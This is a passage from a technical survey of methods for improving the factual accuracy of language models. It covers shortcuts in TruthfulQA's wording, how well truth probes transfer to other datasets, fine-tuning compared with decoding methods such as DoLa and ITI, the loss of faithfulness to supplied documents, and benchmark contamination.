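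This comparison rules out heavy use of the trick but not moderate use, because guessing is also easier with two options. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest. It would score 70% with two options and about 53% with the longer lists. If the odd-one-out trick gave it the right answer to a quarter of the questions it would otherwise guess on, its score on the longer lists would rise to about 65%, still below 70%. The comparison is also weak evidence about models that have trained on TruthfulQA or have its questions in their prompt. In a comment on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, one of the benchmark's authors said they would do various things differently if making such a test in 2025, and welcomed better versions.

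### Six features of the answer text

The binary version still contains cues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-4B on half of it with the questions removed. On the other half, the model picked the correct answer 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that accuracy probably comes from knowledge rather than wording cues. For example, one TruthfulQA answer says that watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system, which a model can recognise as true without the question.

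A classifier with no access to the words' meaning avoids this problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, described each answer with just six features:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "No" or "Nothing"
- how many negation words it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
- how many of its words are distinct, as a share of the total

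They trained a logistic regression, a weighted sum of the features, on four fifths of the 790 answer pairs and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every pair had been tested. It correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2%.

In the full set, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. If no pair contains two such answers, someone who picks the negated opening whenever there is one and otherwise guesses would score about 60%. The word "nothing" is an even clearer sign, appearing in 61 true answers and no false ones. These proportions suggest that a model needs little data to learn the pattern. The 5% comparison on LLaMA-7B has 41 questions, and about ten of 41 true answers would open with a negation.

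A denial is often the right answer to a question about a myth, as Namjoo and colleagues point out, so the cue is not simply a mistake in the benchmark. A person who learned to be wary of such questions would also say "no" more often, but we can't use the score to distinguish this person from someone who says "no" to everything.

Other tests have stronger cues. In HaluEval's question-and-answer set, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A rule based only on length separates them with 93% accuracy. Sun's adapter and the hallucinating copy used in induce-then-contrast decoding were both trained on HaluEval, so they may also have learned this difference in length.

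#### Removing the pairs that give most away

Namjoo and colleagues then removed pairs until their classifier was close to guessing. Their method, Audit-Prune, gives each pair *i* a score that adds up its contribution to the cue over all six features *f*:

score(i) = Σ_f |β(f)| × |d(i, f)| × s(i, f)

Here β(f) is the classifier's weight for the feature, and d(i, f) is the difference in that feature between the pair's true and false answers, measured in standard deviations. s(i, f) is 1 if the difference has the same sign as the average difference over all pairs, and 0 otherwise. For example, true answers have more negations on average, so a pair gets a high score if its true answer has two more negations than its false answer. If the false answer has more, the negation count adds nothing to the score.

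The method repeatedly removes the highest-scoring pair and refits the classifier until the AUC falls from 0.715 to 0.53. The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. Once the AUC reaches 0.53, the method puts back any pair that doesn't push it above that limit again.

The result is TruthfulQA-476, on which the six features give an accuracy of 52.2%. 14 open models rank much as they do on the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.915, although random subsets of the same size averaged 0.961. Pruning also changes the mix of subjects. Only 6 of the 22 superstition pairs remain, compared with 78 of the 100 general misconceptions, probably because the true answer to a question about a superstition is so often that nothing happens. A model that does worse on the pruned set may therefore have relied on the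 cue, or it may be better at superstitions than at other subjects.

### When the wording points the wrong way

A better check reverses the cue. Namjoo and colleagues made 131 new pairs in which the false answer is longer, hedged and opens with a negation, while the true answer is a short, plain statement. For example, the true answer to whether juice cleanses detox the body is that healthy organs remove toxins without special diets, and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second set of 131 pairs covers ordinary factual questions, with answers written without regard to style.

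They then trained classifiers to tell TruthfulQA's true answers from its false ones, using the internal activity of nine language models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. The table shows the classifiers' average accuracy across the nine models.

| Training pairs | Reversed wording | Natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| Full TruthfulQA (790) | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random selection (476) | 42.9% | 61.4% |
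| TruthfulQA-476 | 58.5% | 60.6% |

Five of the nine classifiers trained on the full benchmark chose the false answer more often than the true one when the wording was reversed. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B was right only 27% of the time. Training on the pruned pairs raised average accuracy on reversed wording by 16 points over training on a random selection of the same size, but made little difference on natural wording. This is good evidence that the classifiers had learned the wording. The size of the effect is less certain because some of the reversed false answers are contorted sentences that would be hard to classify anyway.

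ITI uses similar classifiers to choose which attention heads to shift, so the finding also raises a doubt about ITI. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes a related failure. Classifiers that used a model's early layers and were trained on simple statements without "not" mislabeled almost all the negated versions, marking true ones as false and false ones as true. Classifiers that used the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. A direction may therefore mix truth with negation in one layer but not in another.

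### Truth classifiers on other datasets

A truth classifier that relies on TruthfulQA's wording should fail where that wording is absent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They trained a linear probe, the kind of simple classifier ITI uses, to separate TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They also fine-tuned a copy of the whole model to judge the same answers, and asked the original model whether each answer was correct.

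Three of the eight other test sets contain short factual questions (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ). In the other five, the correct answer is a news summary or the right ending to a story or description. The next table shows average accuracy. Guessing would give 50% on every test set.

| Method | TruthfulQA | Short factual questions | Summaries and endings |
|---|---|---|---|
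| Original model, asked directly | 63.0% | 69.8% | 59.4% |
| Probe trained on TruthfulQA | 82.3% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| Whole model trained on TruthfulQA | 79.5% | 64.6% | 51.7% |
| Probe trained on 41 datasets | – | 70.7% | 68.4% |
| Whole model trained on 41 datasets | – | 74.4% | 79.6% |

On TruthfulQA, the probe beat the best baseline by 19 points. On the other eight datasets, it averaged 54.4%, about 9 points below the original model's own judgement. The low score on factual questions is more damaging than the near-chance results on summaries and endings, which are less surprising because the best ending to a story isn't a fact about the world. The fully trained model did better on the factual questions, so some of what it learned carried over, but asking the original model was still more accurate.

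Accuracy may understate how well the probe carries over to other datasets. Under the paper's formula, the probe labels an answer true if the weighted sum of its activations is above zero. If another dataset's activations are all higher or lower, most answers can fall on the same side of zero even when the probe still ranks true answers above false ones. Reporting the AUC for these tests would show whether the probe's direction failed or only its cut-off.

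#### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues next trained the probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, none in the same category as the eight test sets. Average accuracy rose from 54.4% to 69.2%, or to 70.5% with a probe based on the difference between average activations. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of data mattered more than the amount. Negations help tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA but not on most of the other sets, and a probe trained on all of them gains little from relying on negations.

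Two details may make the transfer look somewhat larger than it is. The training data included Natural Questions and TriviaQA with the short answers expanded into sentences, so those two test sets were not entirely new. GPT-4 also wrote false answers for several of the datasets used in both training and testing, and the probe could have learned to recognise answers GPT-4 had made up. Accuracy also rose from 51% to 77% on SciQ, where neither point applies because the wrong answers come from the original exam questions.

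Later studies also disagree about how well truth probes transfer, partly because they differ in how similar the training and test data are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally fail on new tasks. A detector in *DRIFT* (2026) transferred well between question-answering datasets, with most AUCs between 0.75 and 0.93 when it was given both the question and the answer.

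Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, offer an explanation that fits both results. In Llama-3.3-70B, they found some directions that separate true from false in many domains and others that work in only one. Probes trained on one of five kinds of statement, such as empirical facts or facts about fictional worlds, worked on the other four but barely beat chance at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on every one. But shifting activations along a general direction slightly reduced the model's performance, whereas shifting them along domain-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers. So a direction that separates true from false in many domains isn't necessarily useful for making a model truthful.

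Steering learned from TruthfulQA also appears to help on other datasets. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) applied a classifier and steering directions from TruthfulQA to Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and scored higher than both the unsteered model and ITI. These are multiple-choice results, like Li and colleagues' earlier gains on the same datasets. They show that the directions contain more than TruthfulQA's wording, but not how much of the gain on TruthfulQA itself comes from that wording.

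### The case for a truthful persona

The link between an answer's style and its truth may come from the model's training text. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, start from the fact that this text comes from many writers. Some, such as health agencies and serious newspapers, are accurate on most subjects and may also write in similar ways. Grouping these writers together helps a model predict their text. Joshi and colleagues call the group's common features a truthful persona.

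If models work like this, fine-tuning on true answers about blood types could make a model more accurate about the climate. It would answer as an accurate writer would, using only what it already knew about the climate. The improvement would be real even if this persona is tied to a certain tone.

The first piece of evidence comes from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA. A probe that used only the model's activity on the question predicted whether its answer would be true, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65%. This result fits the idea that the model settles on a persona before it answers, but it would also fit a model that finds some kinds of question harder than others.

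The second experiment is closer to the comparisons with decoding methods. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of TruthfulQA and tested it on the remaining 164 questions. They trained one copy on the true answers and another on the false ones. They also trained two controls on the same amount of ordinary question-and-answer data, one from TriviaQA and one from MS MARCO, a reading comprehension dataset. All the models also answered 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions, after the researchers removed any that were similar to TruthfulQA.

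| Fine-tuning of Alpaca | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training on true answers added 26 points on TruthfulQA by human judgement but only 5 points, or about four questions, on the separate set. The 95% intervals on that set are roughly 10 points either way, so there may have been no gain. Training on false answers had a clearer effect, lowering the score on the separate set by 23.5 points. The experiment therefore shows that training a model to repeat myths carries over to new myths, but it doesn't show the same for training a model to be truthful.

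The gain from true answers was 35 points when scored by GPT-judge, 9 more than when scored by human judges. GPT-judge's training data included about 6,900 of the benchmark's reference answers, so it may overrate a model that has learned to imitate their wording.

#### Could the wording explain it?

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many TruthfulQA questions contain false assumptions and that "no" is often correct. They checked for such shortcuts with the separate set of misconceptions, but the gain there may have been due to chance. Three other results fit the persona hypothesis, but they would fit just as well if the model had learned a habit of denying claims.

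In one test, whole categories were left out of training, such as a group that included superstitions, conspiracies and stereotypes. The model still improved on the missing categories, almost as much as when it had trained on all of them. A persona would have this effect, but denials are also common in other parts of TruthfulQA, so the model could have learned to answer with denials in one category and done the same in another.

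Training on 20% of the benchmark worked as well as training on 80%, which suggests that the model was changing how it answers instead of learning individual facts. The result is equally consistent with the model learning a habit of denial, since a simple habit should be quick to learn.

The TriviaQA and MS MARCO controls show that practice with questions and answers is not enough. They can't rule out a habit of denial, because trivia answers are mostly names and dates. A more useful control would train on questions from outside TruthfulQA that involve no popular myths, such as whether Paris is in Spain, but have the same proportion of "no" and "nothing" answers as TruthfulQA. If that training raised the TruthfulQA score nearly as much, the persona would explain little of the gain.

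The harm from training on false answers is also inconclusive. A model trained to say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck learns to accept the assumptions in questions, and that habit would produce errors about other myths too.

#### Personas in an artificial world

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a persona can form at all by training small models from scratch on made-up arithmetic. Each equation names the "agent" that wrote it, and each operator has a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition, so 3 and 2 give 5, while unreliable agents treat it as subtraction and write 1.

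In one version of this world, some agents were reliable with every operator and others with none. The researchers introduced new agents that used three operators either all correctly or all wrongly, and asked the model how each agent would use a fourth. The model predicted the true meaning for agents that had been right and the false meaning for those that had been wrong. In a second version, each of the original agents was right about a different pair of operators, and this pattern disappeared.

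In a further test, the model's internal activity contained both the true and the false result, whichever agent was writing. If large models do the same, fine-tuning only has to change which stored answer they give. This would explain why a few examples can help so much, and the improvement would count as better use of knowledge they already have.

The experiment shows that the mechanism is possible in a setting where each agent has its own label and reliable agents agree on almost everything. It can't identify which features mark the persona in a real model, and Joshi and colleagues say those features could be spurious.

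### Testing a tuned model for a habit of denial

These results show that TruthfulQA has a shortcut and that classifiers trained on the benchmark often use it, but not that a particular tuned model does. As Chandak and colleagues note, a model that could answer from the options alone may still use the question when given both. A model that writes its own answers might also have learned to deny myths because it recognises them as myths.

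Finding out takes questions on which a habit of denial and better accuracy lead to different answers. One possible test would fine-tune a model on half of TruthfulQA and compare it with the original on three sets of open questions:

| Question set | Example | True answer | Change from a habit of denial | Change from better use of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back TruthfulQA | What happens if a black cat crosses your path? | Nothing in particular | Rise | Rise |
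| Ordinary questions in the same form | What happens if you walk under a waterfall? | You get wet | Fall | Little change |
| Surprising truths | Is a banana a berry? | Yes, in botany | Fall | Rise |

Lin and colleagues already made questions of the second kind by changing one to three words in TruthfulQA's questions to turn them into simple trivia or common-sense questions. The largest GPT-3 model answered most of them truthfully. A model that starts with a high score on these questions can show a large drop. The third set would have to be new, and it should contain only facts that the original model can state in some other context, such as when asked to list botanical berries. Otherwise, a wrong answer might mean that the model lacks the fact.

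People or a judge model given the reference answers should score all three sets instead of GPT-judge, which was trained on TruthfulQA and so could favour the tuned model. Detecting a change of 5 to 10 points would take several hundred questions per set.

Suppose the tuned model gains 25 points on the first set, stays level on the second and loses 20 on the third. The model can then distinguish myth-like questions from ordinary ones, but it has learned to answer "no" whenever something sounds like a myth. Testing on the second set alone would not have revealed this.

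## How to compare an in-domain gain with a general one

To choose between tuning a model and using a general method, a developer needs to know how much each improves accuracy on two groups of questions. The in-domain gain is the improvement on the kind of questions used for training or for choosing settings, and the general gain is the improvement on all other questions. The table gives both gains, in percentage points, for the main cases.

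| Study and method | Target data used | Relation of training to test | Metric at home | Gain at home | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, demonstrations | 41 questions | Same dataset, new items | True\*Info | +19.0 | Not tested |
| Li and colleagues, ITI | 41 questions, 81 for settings | Same dataset, new items | True\*Info | +13.0 | +1.5 to +4.7 |
| Joshi and colleagues, fine-tuning | 80% of TruthfulQA | Same dataset, new items | Truth, human judges | +26 | +5 |
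| Tian and colleagues, DPO on Llama-2 | Biographies of 296 people | Same dataset, new items | FActScore | +19.4 | Not tested |
| Yuan and colleagues, DPO on Llama-2 chat | 2,730 biography pairs | Same dataset, new items | FActScore | +5.2 | +2.0, +13.2, −3.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, DPO on Llama-3 | 2,777 biography pairs | Same dataset, new items | FActScore | +5.6 | +3.2, −26.9, −4.1 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, DPO on Qwen2 | 24,000 short questions | Same dataset, new items | Accuracy | +2.5 | +2.0 on average |
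| Chuang and colleagues, DoLa on LLaMA-7B | Choice of two layer ranges | No training | True\*Info | +13.9 | Mostly +1 to +4 |
| Sun, chain of thought on Llama-3 | None | No training | True and informative | +12.0 | +19.4, +5.6 |

Every adapted model improved on in-domain items it had not trained on. Results on other kinds of questions varied much more, from a gain of 13 points to a loss of 27. Two of the three largest in-domain gains come from experiments with no test on another kind of question. All the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gains may differ in size for the strongest current systems.

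A tuned model handles a new subject more easily than a new kind of task. *FactAlign* (2024) describes a model trained on 19 topics from LongFact and tested on 19 others. The model did slightly worse on the unseen topics but still clearly beat the baselines. The test still required long factual answers, so it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a false premise or a question with a one-word answer.

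### The break-even share

Suppose a share *p* of users' real questions is in-domain. Tuning gains G_in points on those questions and G_out on the rest, while a general method gains G on all of them. Tuning is better when

*p* × G_in + (1 − *p*) × G_out > G

Subtracting G_out from both sides gives *p* × (G_in − G_out) > G − G_out. If tuning helps more at home than elsewhere, dividing by the bracket gives the break-even share:

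*p* > (G − G_out) ÷ (G_in − G_out)

For Llama-2 biographies, G_in, the gain over the SFT model, is 19.4 points. Tian and colleagues did not measure the other two values this rule needs. If we assume that tuning loses 2 points elsewhere and a general method gains 2 points everywhere, the break-even share is 4 ÷ 21.4, or about 19%. Tuning is then the better choice if requests for biographies make up more than that share of the questions.

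The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | G_in | G_out | G | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 19.4 | −2 | 2 | 19% |
| No loss elsewhere | 19.4 | 0 | 2 | 10% |
| Llama-3's average loss elsewhere | 19.4 | −9.3 | 2 | 39% |
| General method has no effect | 19.4 | −2 | 0 | 9% |
| General method gains as much as chain of thought on TruthfulQA | 19.4 | −2 | 12 | 65% |
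| Tuning starts from the chat model | 4.7 | −2 | 2 | 60% |

The last row uses the gain from the larger 2024 biography test. This row may be the most realistic for developers, who usually start with a finished chat model.

Measurements by Yuan and colleagues can replace two of the three values. Averaged over their three out-of-domain tests, DPO gained 4.1 points on Llama-2, so tuning beats a general method that gains 2 points, whatever the share of biographies. On Llama-3, DPO lost 9.3 points, so the break-even share is 76%. These averages weight the three tests equally, but real users' questions probably won't be evenly split among them.

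A general method's gain can also depend on the subject. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2-Chat, DoLa added 5.4 points on biographies and lost 5.4 on medical answers, although the 2024 tests showed small gains on both. With different gains g_in and g_out for the general method, tuning is better when

*p* × (G_in − g_in) > (1 − *p*) × (g_out − G_out)

The share *p* is uncertain too. If 40 of 200 sampled questions are in-domain, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 26%. That interval is too wide to show whether *p* is above a break-even share of 19%.

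A developer who can reliably recognise in-domain questions could use both methods, sending those questions to the tuned model and applying the general method to the rest. With 10% biographies and the values from the original example, the overall gain would be 3.7 points, compared with 2 for the general method alone.

#### Putting the gains on one scale

The rule adds the gains together, so they need the same unit. One point of FActScore is one claim in a hundred, while one point of accuracy is one question in a hundred. Neither measures how much harm a wrong answer does.

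*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that could serve as a common unit for comparing gains on short questions. It gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal or a partly correct answer, then averages the results and multiplies by 100. Suppose a method raises correct answers from 40% to 45% and wrong ones from 40% to 50% because the model refuses less often. Accuracy rises by 5 points, but this score falls by 5. A developer can change the penalty to suit the use. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, the penalty becomes 3 points and the same change lowers the score by 25.

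### What a fair comparison holds equal

Sun compares a 32.6-point gain from ITI on Alpaca with a 2.0-point loss from a trained adapter on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The adapter was not trained on any TruthfulQA questions, whereas Li and colleagues used half the benchmark at a time to find ITI's directions for Alpaca. The models' starting scores also differed by almost 30 points. Sun calls the comparison illustrative for this reason, but it shows that comparing two published gains directly can be misleading.

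#### The same examples for both methods

If one method gets 300 labelled examples, the other should get them too. The obvious way for a general method to use them is as demonstrations in the prompt. Li and colleagues did this with ITI, but the comparison of DPO with DoLa by Tian and colleagues lacks this baseline. Their DoLa runs did not use the accuracy labels used for DPO training.

The missing test is to put the most accurate training biographies in the prompt and then decode with DoLa. This could close much of the gap between DoLa and fine-tuning, since in *FLAME* the pretrained Llama-2-70B beat every fine-tuned version when given five example biographies. If DoLa with demonstrations gained 15 points and tuning gained 19, only 4 points would depend on changing the weights.

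Prompt length limits how closely the two methods can be matched in number of examples. At about 200 tokens each, one biography for each of the 296 people would take roughly 60,000 tokens. That far exceeds Llama-2's context window, but many current models can handle it. With older models, the comparison would have to use several smaller sets, such as 5, 10 and 20 examples for both methods.

#### Tuning effort

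General methods also have settings to choose. DoLa's users pick a range of layers and, as Sakai and colleagues note, may keep only the even-numbered ones to save time. Sun tried seven DoLa settings, three strengths of ITI and 43 versions of the adapter.

Trying more settings makes a large gain more likely by chance. Suppose no setting has any effect and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of seven settings will seem to gain 2.7 points on average, and the best of 43 will seem to gain 4.4. Testing the settings on the same questions makes their errors less independent, which shrinks this effect. Giving each side the same number of trials and scoring the best setting from each on new questions removes most of the advantage.

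The same thing can happen across a whole field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) notes that when many researchers try to improve scores on one popular benchmark, the methods that become established tend to suit that benchmark, even if no test items leak. DoLa and ITI both became known through TruthfulQA, so their scores on it may also overstate how well they work.

#### Starting model and answer length

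Tuning produced a much smaller gain over the chat model than over the SFT model, so in-domain and general gains should be measured against the same starting model. That model should be the one the developer would otherwise use.

Length can change a comparison just as much. In the 2023 biography test, DoLa raised Llama-1's share of correct claims from 56.8% to 75.4%, but the average biography shrank from 26 claims to 16, and its correct claims fell from 13.8 to 11.8. The model tuned on Wikipedia-scored pairs made 14.8 correct claims and 3.8 false ones, so it made more correct claims and fewer false ones than the original Llama-1. Asking every model for ten claims, or scoring only the first ten, would make the percentages easier to compare.

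Sun's adapter shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Its gain of 1.0 point on 100 questions fell to 0.5 among answers of similar length and became a loss of 2.2 among answers that weren't refusals. All three figures are within the noise, but a larger gain could disappear in the same way. The seven-point checklist includes reporting results for these subsets.

The scorer should also be independent of the training labels. *Mask-DPO* (2025) used a model called ANAH-v2 both to label the training sentences and to score the in-domain test of 177 questions. It also scored that test with FActScore, in case the fine-tuned model had only learned to produce answers that ANAH-v2 rates highly. It used FActScore alone for the out-of-domain test of 183 biographies, because ANAH-v2 had not been trained on that task.

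### Ignoring the document in front of the model

A model that relies more on its stored knowledge may rely less on a document the user supplies. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models.

They used MQuAKE, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning. The prompt supplies facts that contradict what the model learned in training, and the model should answer as if they were true. One prompt states that Stan Lee created the show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. In the example, Stan Lee's wife was an American citizen, so the faithful answer is German.

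The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The third column gives results with ten worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives results with MeLLo, which splits the question into steps and checks each answer against a retrieved fact.

| Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | Follows the supplied facts | With MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 81.3% | 54.5% |
| DoLa | 32.9% | 66.5% | 39.4% |
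| Induce-then-contrast | 46.3% | 64.9% | 29.8% |
| ITI | 37.0% | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| TruthX, which edits internal representations | 54.2% | 32.7% | 22.6% |
| RECITE, which recalls passages before answering | – | 62.5% | – |
| DPO on the model's own ratings | – | 57.8% | – |
| Fine-tuning for honesty, two versions | – | 48.9%, 56.2% | – |

Every method made the model less faithful to the supplied facts, including DoLa and ITI, which did not raise MC1. TruthX had the largest gain in MC1 and the largest loss of faithfulness. With ten examples and chain-of-thought reasoning, it lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 26.5%, a relative drop of 67.9%. The figure in the abstract is 69.7%, probably because two digits were swapped.

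To look for a cause, Bi and colleagues compared the probabilities of the stored answer and the supplied one in 2,000 cases. All the methods they checked made the stored answer more probable and the supplied one less probable. With TruthX, the stored answer became more probable than the supplied one. This supports their explanation that the methods make the model overconfident in what it already knows.

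The test is harsh. In some cases the unfaithful model corrected the prompt and said the main language of the United States is English, a correction most users would want. The score also counts some formatting failures as unfaithful. A better test for everyday use would supply true but recent information, such as a revised drug dose, and check whether the model uses it.

Both kinds of method need this check. The trained models in the table lost 24 to 32 points, compared with 14 to 16 for DoLa, ITI and induce-then-contrast. However, those models had been trained for honesty or self-assessed accuracy in general, and Bi and colleagues did not test a model tuned on biographies.

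Losses on a small share of requests can cancel most of a general method's gain. Suppose DoLa gains 2 points on 90% of requests but loses 14.8 points on the other 10%, which include a document that contradicts the model's knowledge. The overall gain is then only about 0.3 points.

### Labels, training and computing

The methods incur their costs at different stages:

| Method | Labels | Training | Extra work for each answer |
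|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A few dozen good answers | None | Reading the examples |
| ITI | A few dozen labelled questions or more | Small classifiers | Almost none |
| Preference tuning | Usually thousands of ranked pairs | Some or all of the weights | None |
| DoLa | A small set for choosing layers | None | Draft predictions from earlier layers |
| Contrastive decoding with a second model | A small set for choosing settings | None, or a hallucinating copy | Running the second model |
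| Self-critique | None | None | Writing and revising a draft |

Human labels are expensive for long answers. Tian and colleagues cite about $2,000 for checking 505 biographies, at around nine minutes each. At that rate, their 2,960 training biographies would have cost almost $12,000. They used automatic scorers instead, which need a lot of computing. With 26 claims per biography, the consistency scorer would need about 1.5 million short answers.

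Fine-tuning can require little computing and data. Yuan and colleagues updated all the weights of each model on four A100 graphics processors, with three passes through about 2,700 pairs. A tuned model needs no more computing per answer than the original, whereas contrasting a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one takes roughly 50% more than running the larger model alone.

Which method is cheaper depends on how many questions the model will answer. As a hypothetical example, if tuning costs $1,000 and the alternative adds a tenth of a cent to each answer, tuning becomes cheaper after a million answers. A developer who replaces the underlying model every few months also has to pay for tuning again each time, but can usually reuse the same demonstrations.

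### Private and refreshed tests

Public benchmarks make a fair comparison difficult because developers can train on them, sometimes by accident. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) consider TruthfulQA saturated for this reason and report errors in its answer key. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) points out that searching the training data for exact matches misses rephrased or translated questions.

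Newer benchmarks keep some questions private or write new ones:

| Benchmark | Protection | What a developer can still practise on |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Parametric | 1,052 of 2,104 questions are private | 1,052 public questions made in the same way |
| AA-Omniscience | Only part of its 6,000 questions is public | The public part, and when to refuse |
| HalluLens | New questions for every test | Unlimited questions from its public code |

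The questions in FACTS Parametric have single facts that appear in Wikipedia as answers. It is one of four tests that Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Kaggle, a Google platform, runs every evaluation, and the published score is the average of the public and private halves. That average can hide memorisation of the public half, which the private half should expose. If a model gains 20 points on the public half by memorising it and nothing on the private half, its published score still rises by 10 points. Separate scores would show that the model improved only on the public half.

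To test a closed model, Kaggle has to send the private questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep a copy. Google researchers wrote the benchmark and Google's models compete on it, so rivals have to trust that the people training those models don't see the private half. Developers could instead submit their models to a trusted third party, but *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that this creates significant bottlenecks.

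Bang and colleagues take the other approach and generate questions from Wikipedia during each evaluation. Their tasks cover short answers, long answers and questions about things that don't exist. A model can't memorise the questions in advance, but it can still be trained on the three tasks. Changing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes a later test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 5,000 new short questions and judged the answers. Llama models had done both in the earlier version. A difference from earlier scores could therefore come from the tested model, the questions or the judge.

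New questions may also ask about old facts. Jackson and colleagues can keep adding questions to AA-Omniscience because an automated agent writes them, but fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. Training a model to refuse questions can also raise its score. A model that refused every question would have scored zero, enough to place fourth among the 36 models tested.

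Private and refreshed questions therefore protect mainly against the closest level of similarity, where training and test share the same items. They protect much less against training on the same dataset or task. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adds that a new test, like an old one, may measure the wrong thing, and that someone can obtain new questions the day they are written. A comparison between tuning and a general method still needs a test that differs in kind from the training data and is chosen after the tuning is finished.

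### A clinic and a general assistant

A clinic might use a model almost entirely for questions about common illnesses. In the 2024 medical test, tuning Llama-2-Chat raised the share of correct claims by 4.8 points, and DoLa raised it by 0.5. If tuning again lowers accuracy by 2 points elsewhere, the two methods break even when 37% of questions are in-domain. With 95% of its questions in-domain, the clinic would gain about 4.5 points overall from tuning.

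But still only 66.7% of the tuned model's claims were correct and relevant, far too few for unsupervised medical advice. Switching to a stronger model would probably help the clinic more than either method. The best model for the clinic may not be the one that leads overall, because Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different companies led in their six domains, which include health.

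The clinic should also test whether the model follows the clinic's guidelines when they differ from what the model learned. Scores for stored knowledge don't predict this well. In the December 2025 FACTS results, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than Claude 4.5 Opus on stored facts (57.1% to 30.6%) but lower on staying faithful to a document (36.2% to 62.1%).

Any single kind of question is a small share of what users ask a general assistant. If 5% of requests are for biographies, tuning the chat model on biographies would gain 4.7 points on those requests and, under the same assumption, lose 2 points on the rest. That is a net loss of 1.7 points, so even a weak general method would be better.

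The maker can also train on many kinds of question. Training on short questions about many subjects raised Qwen2's score by 2.5 points in-domain and 2.0 points out-of-domain, which would beat any general method that gains less than 2 points, whatever the mix of requests. An average can still hide a serious failure, so the maker should also check the worst result across the tests. Llama-3's 27-point drop on questions with false premises, for example, would matter even if every other score improved.
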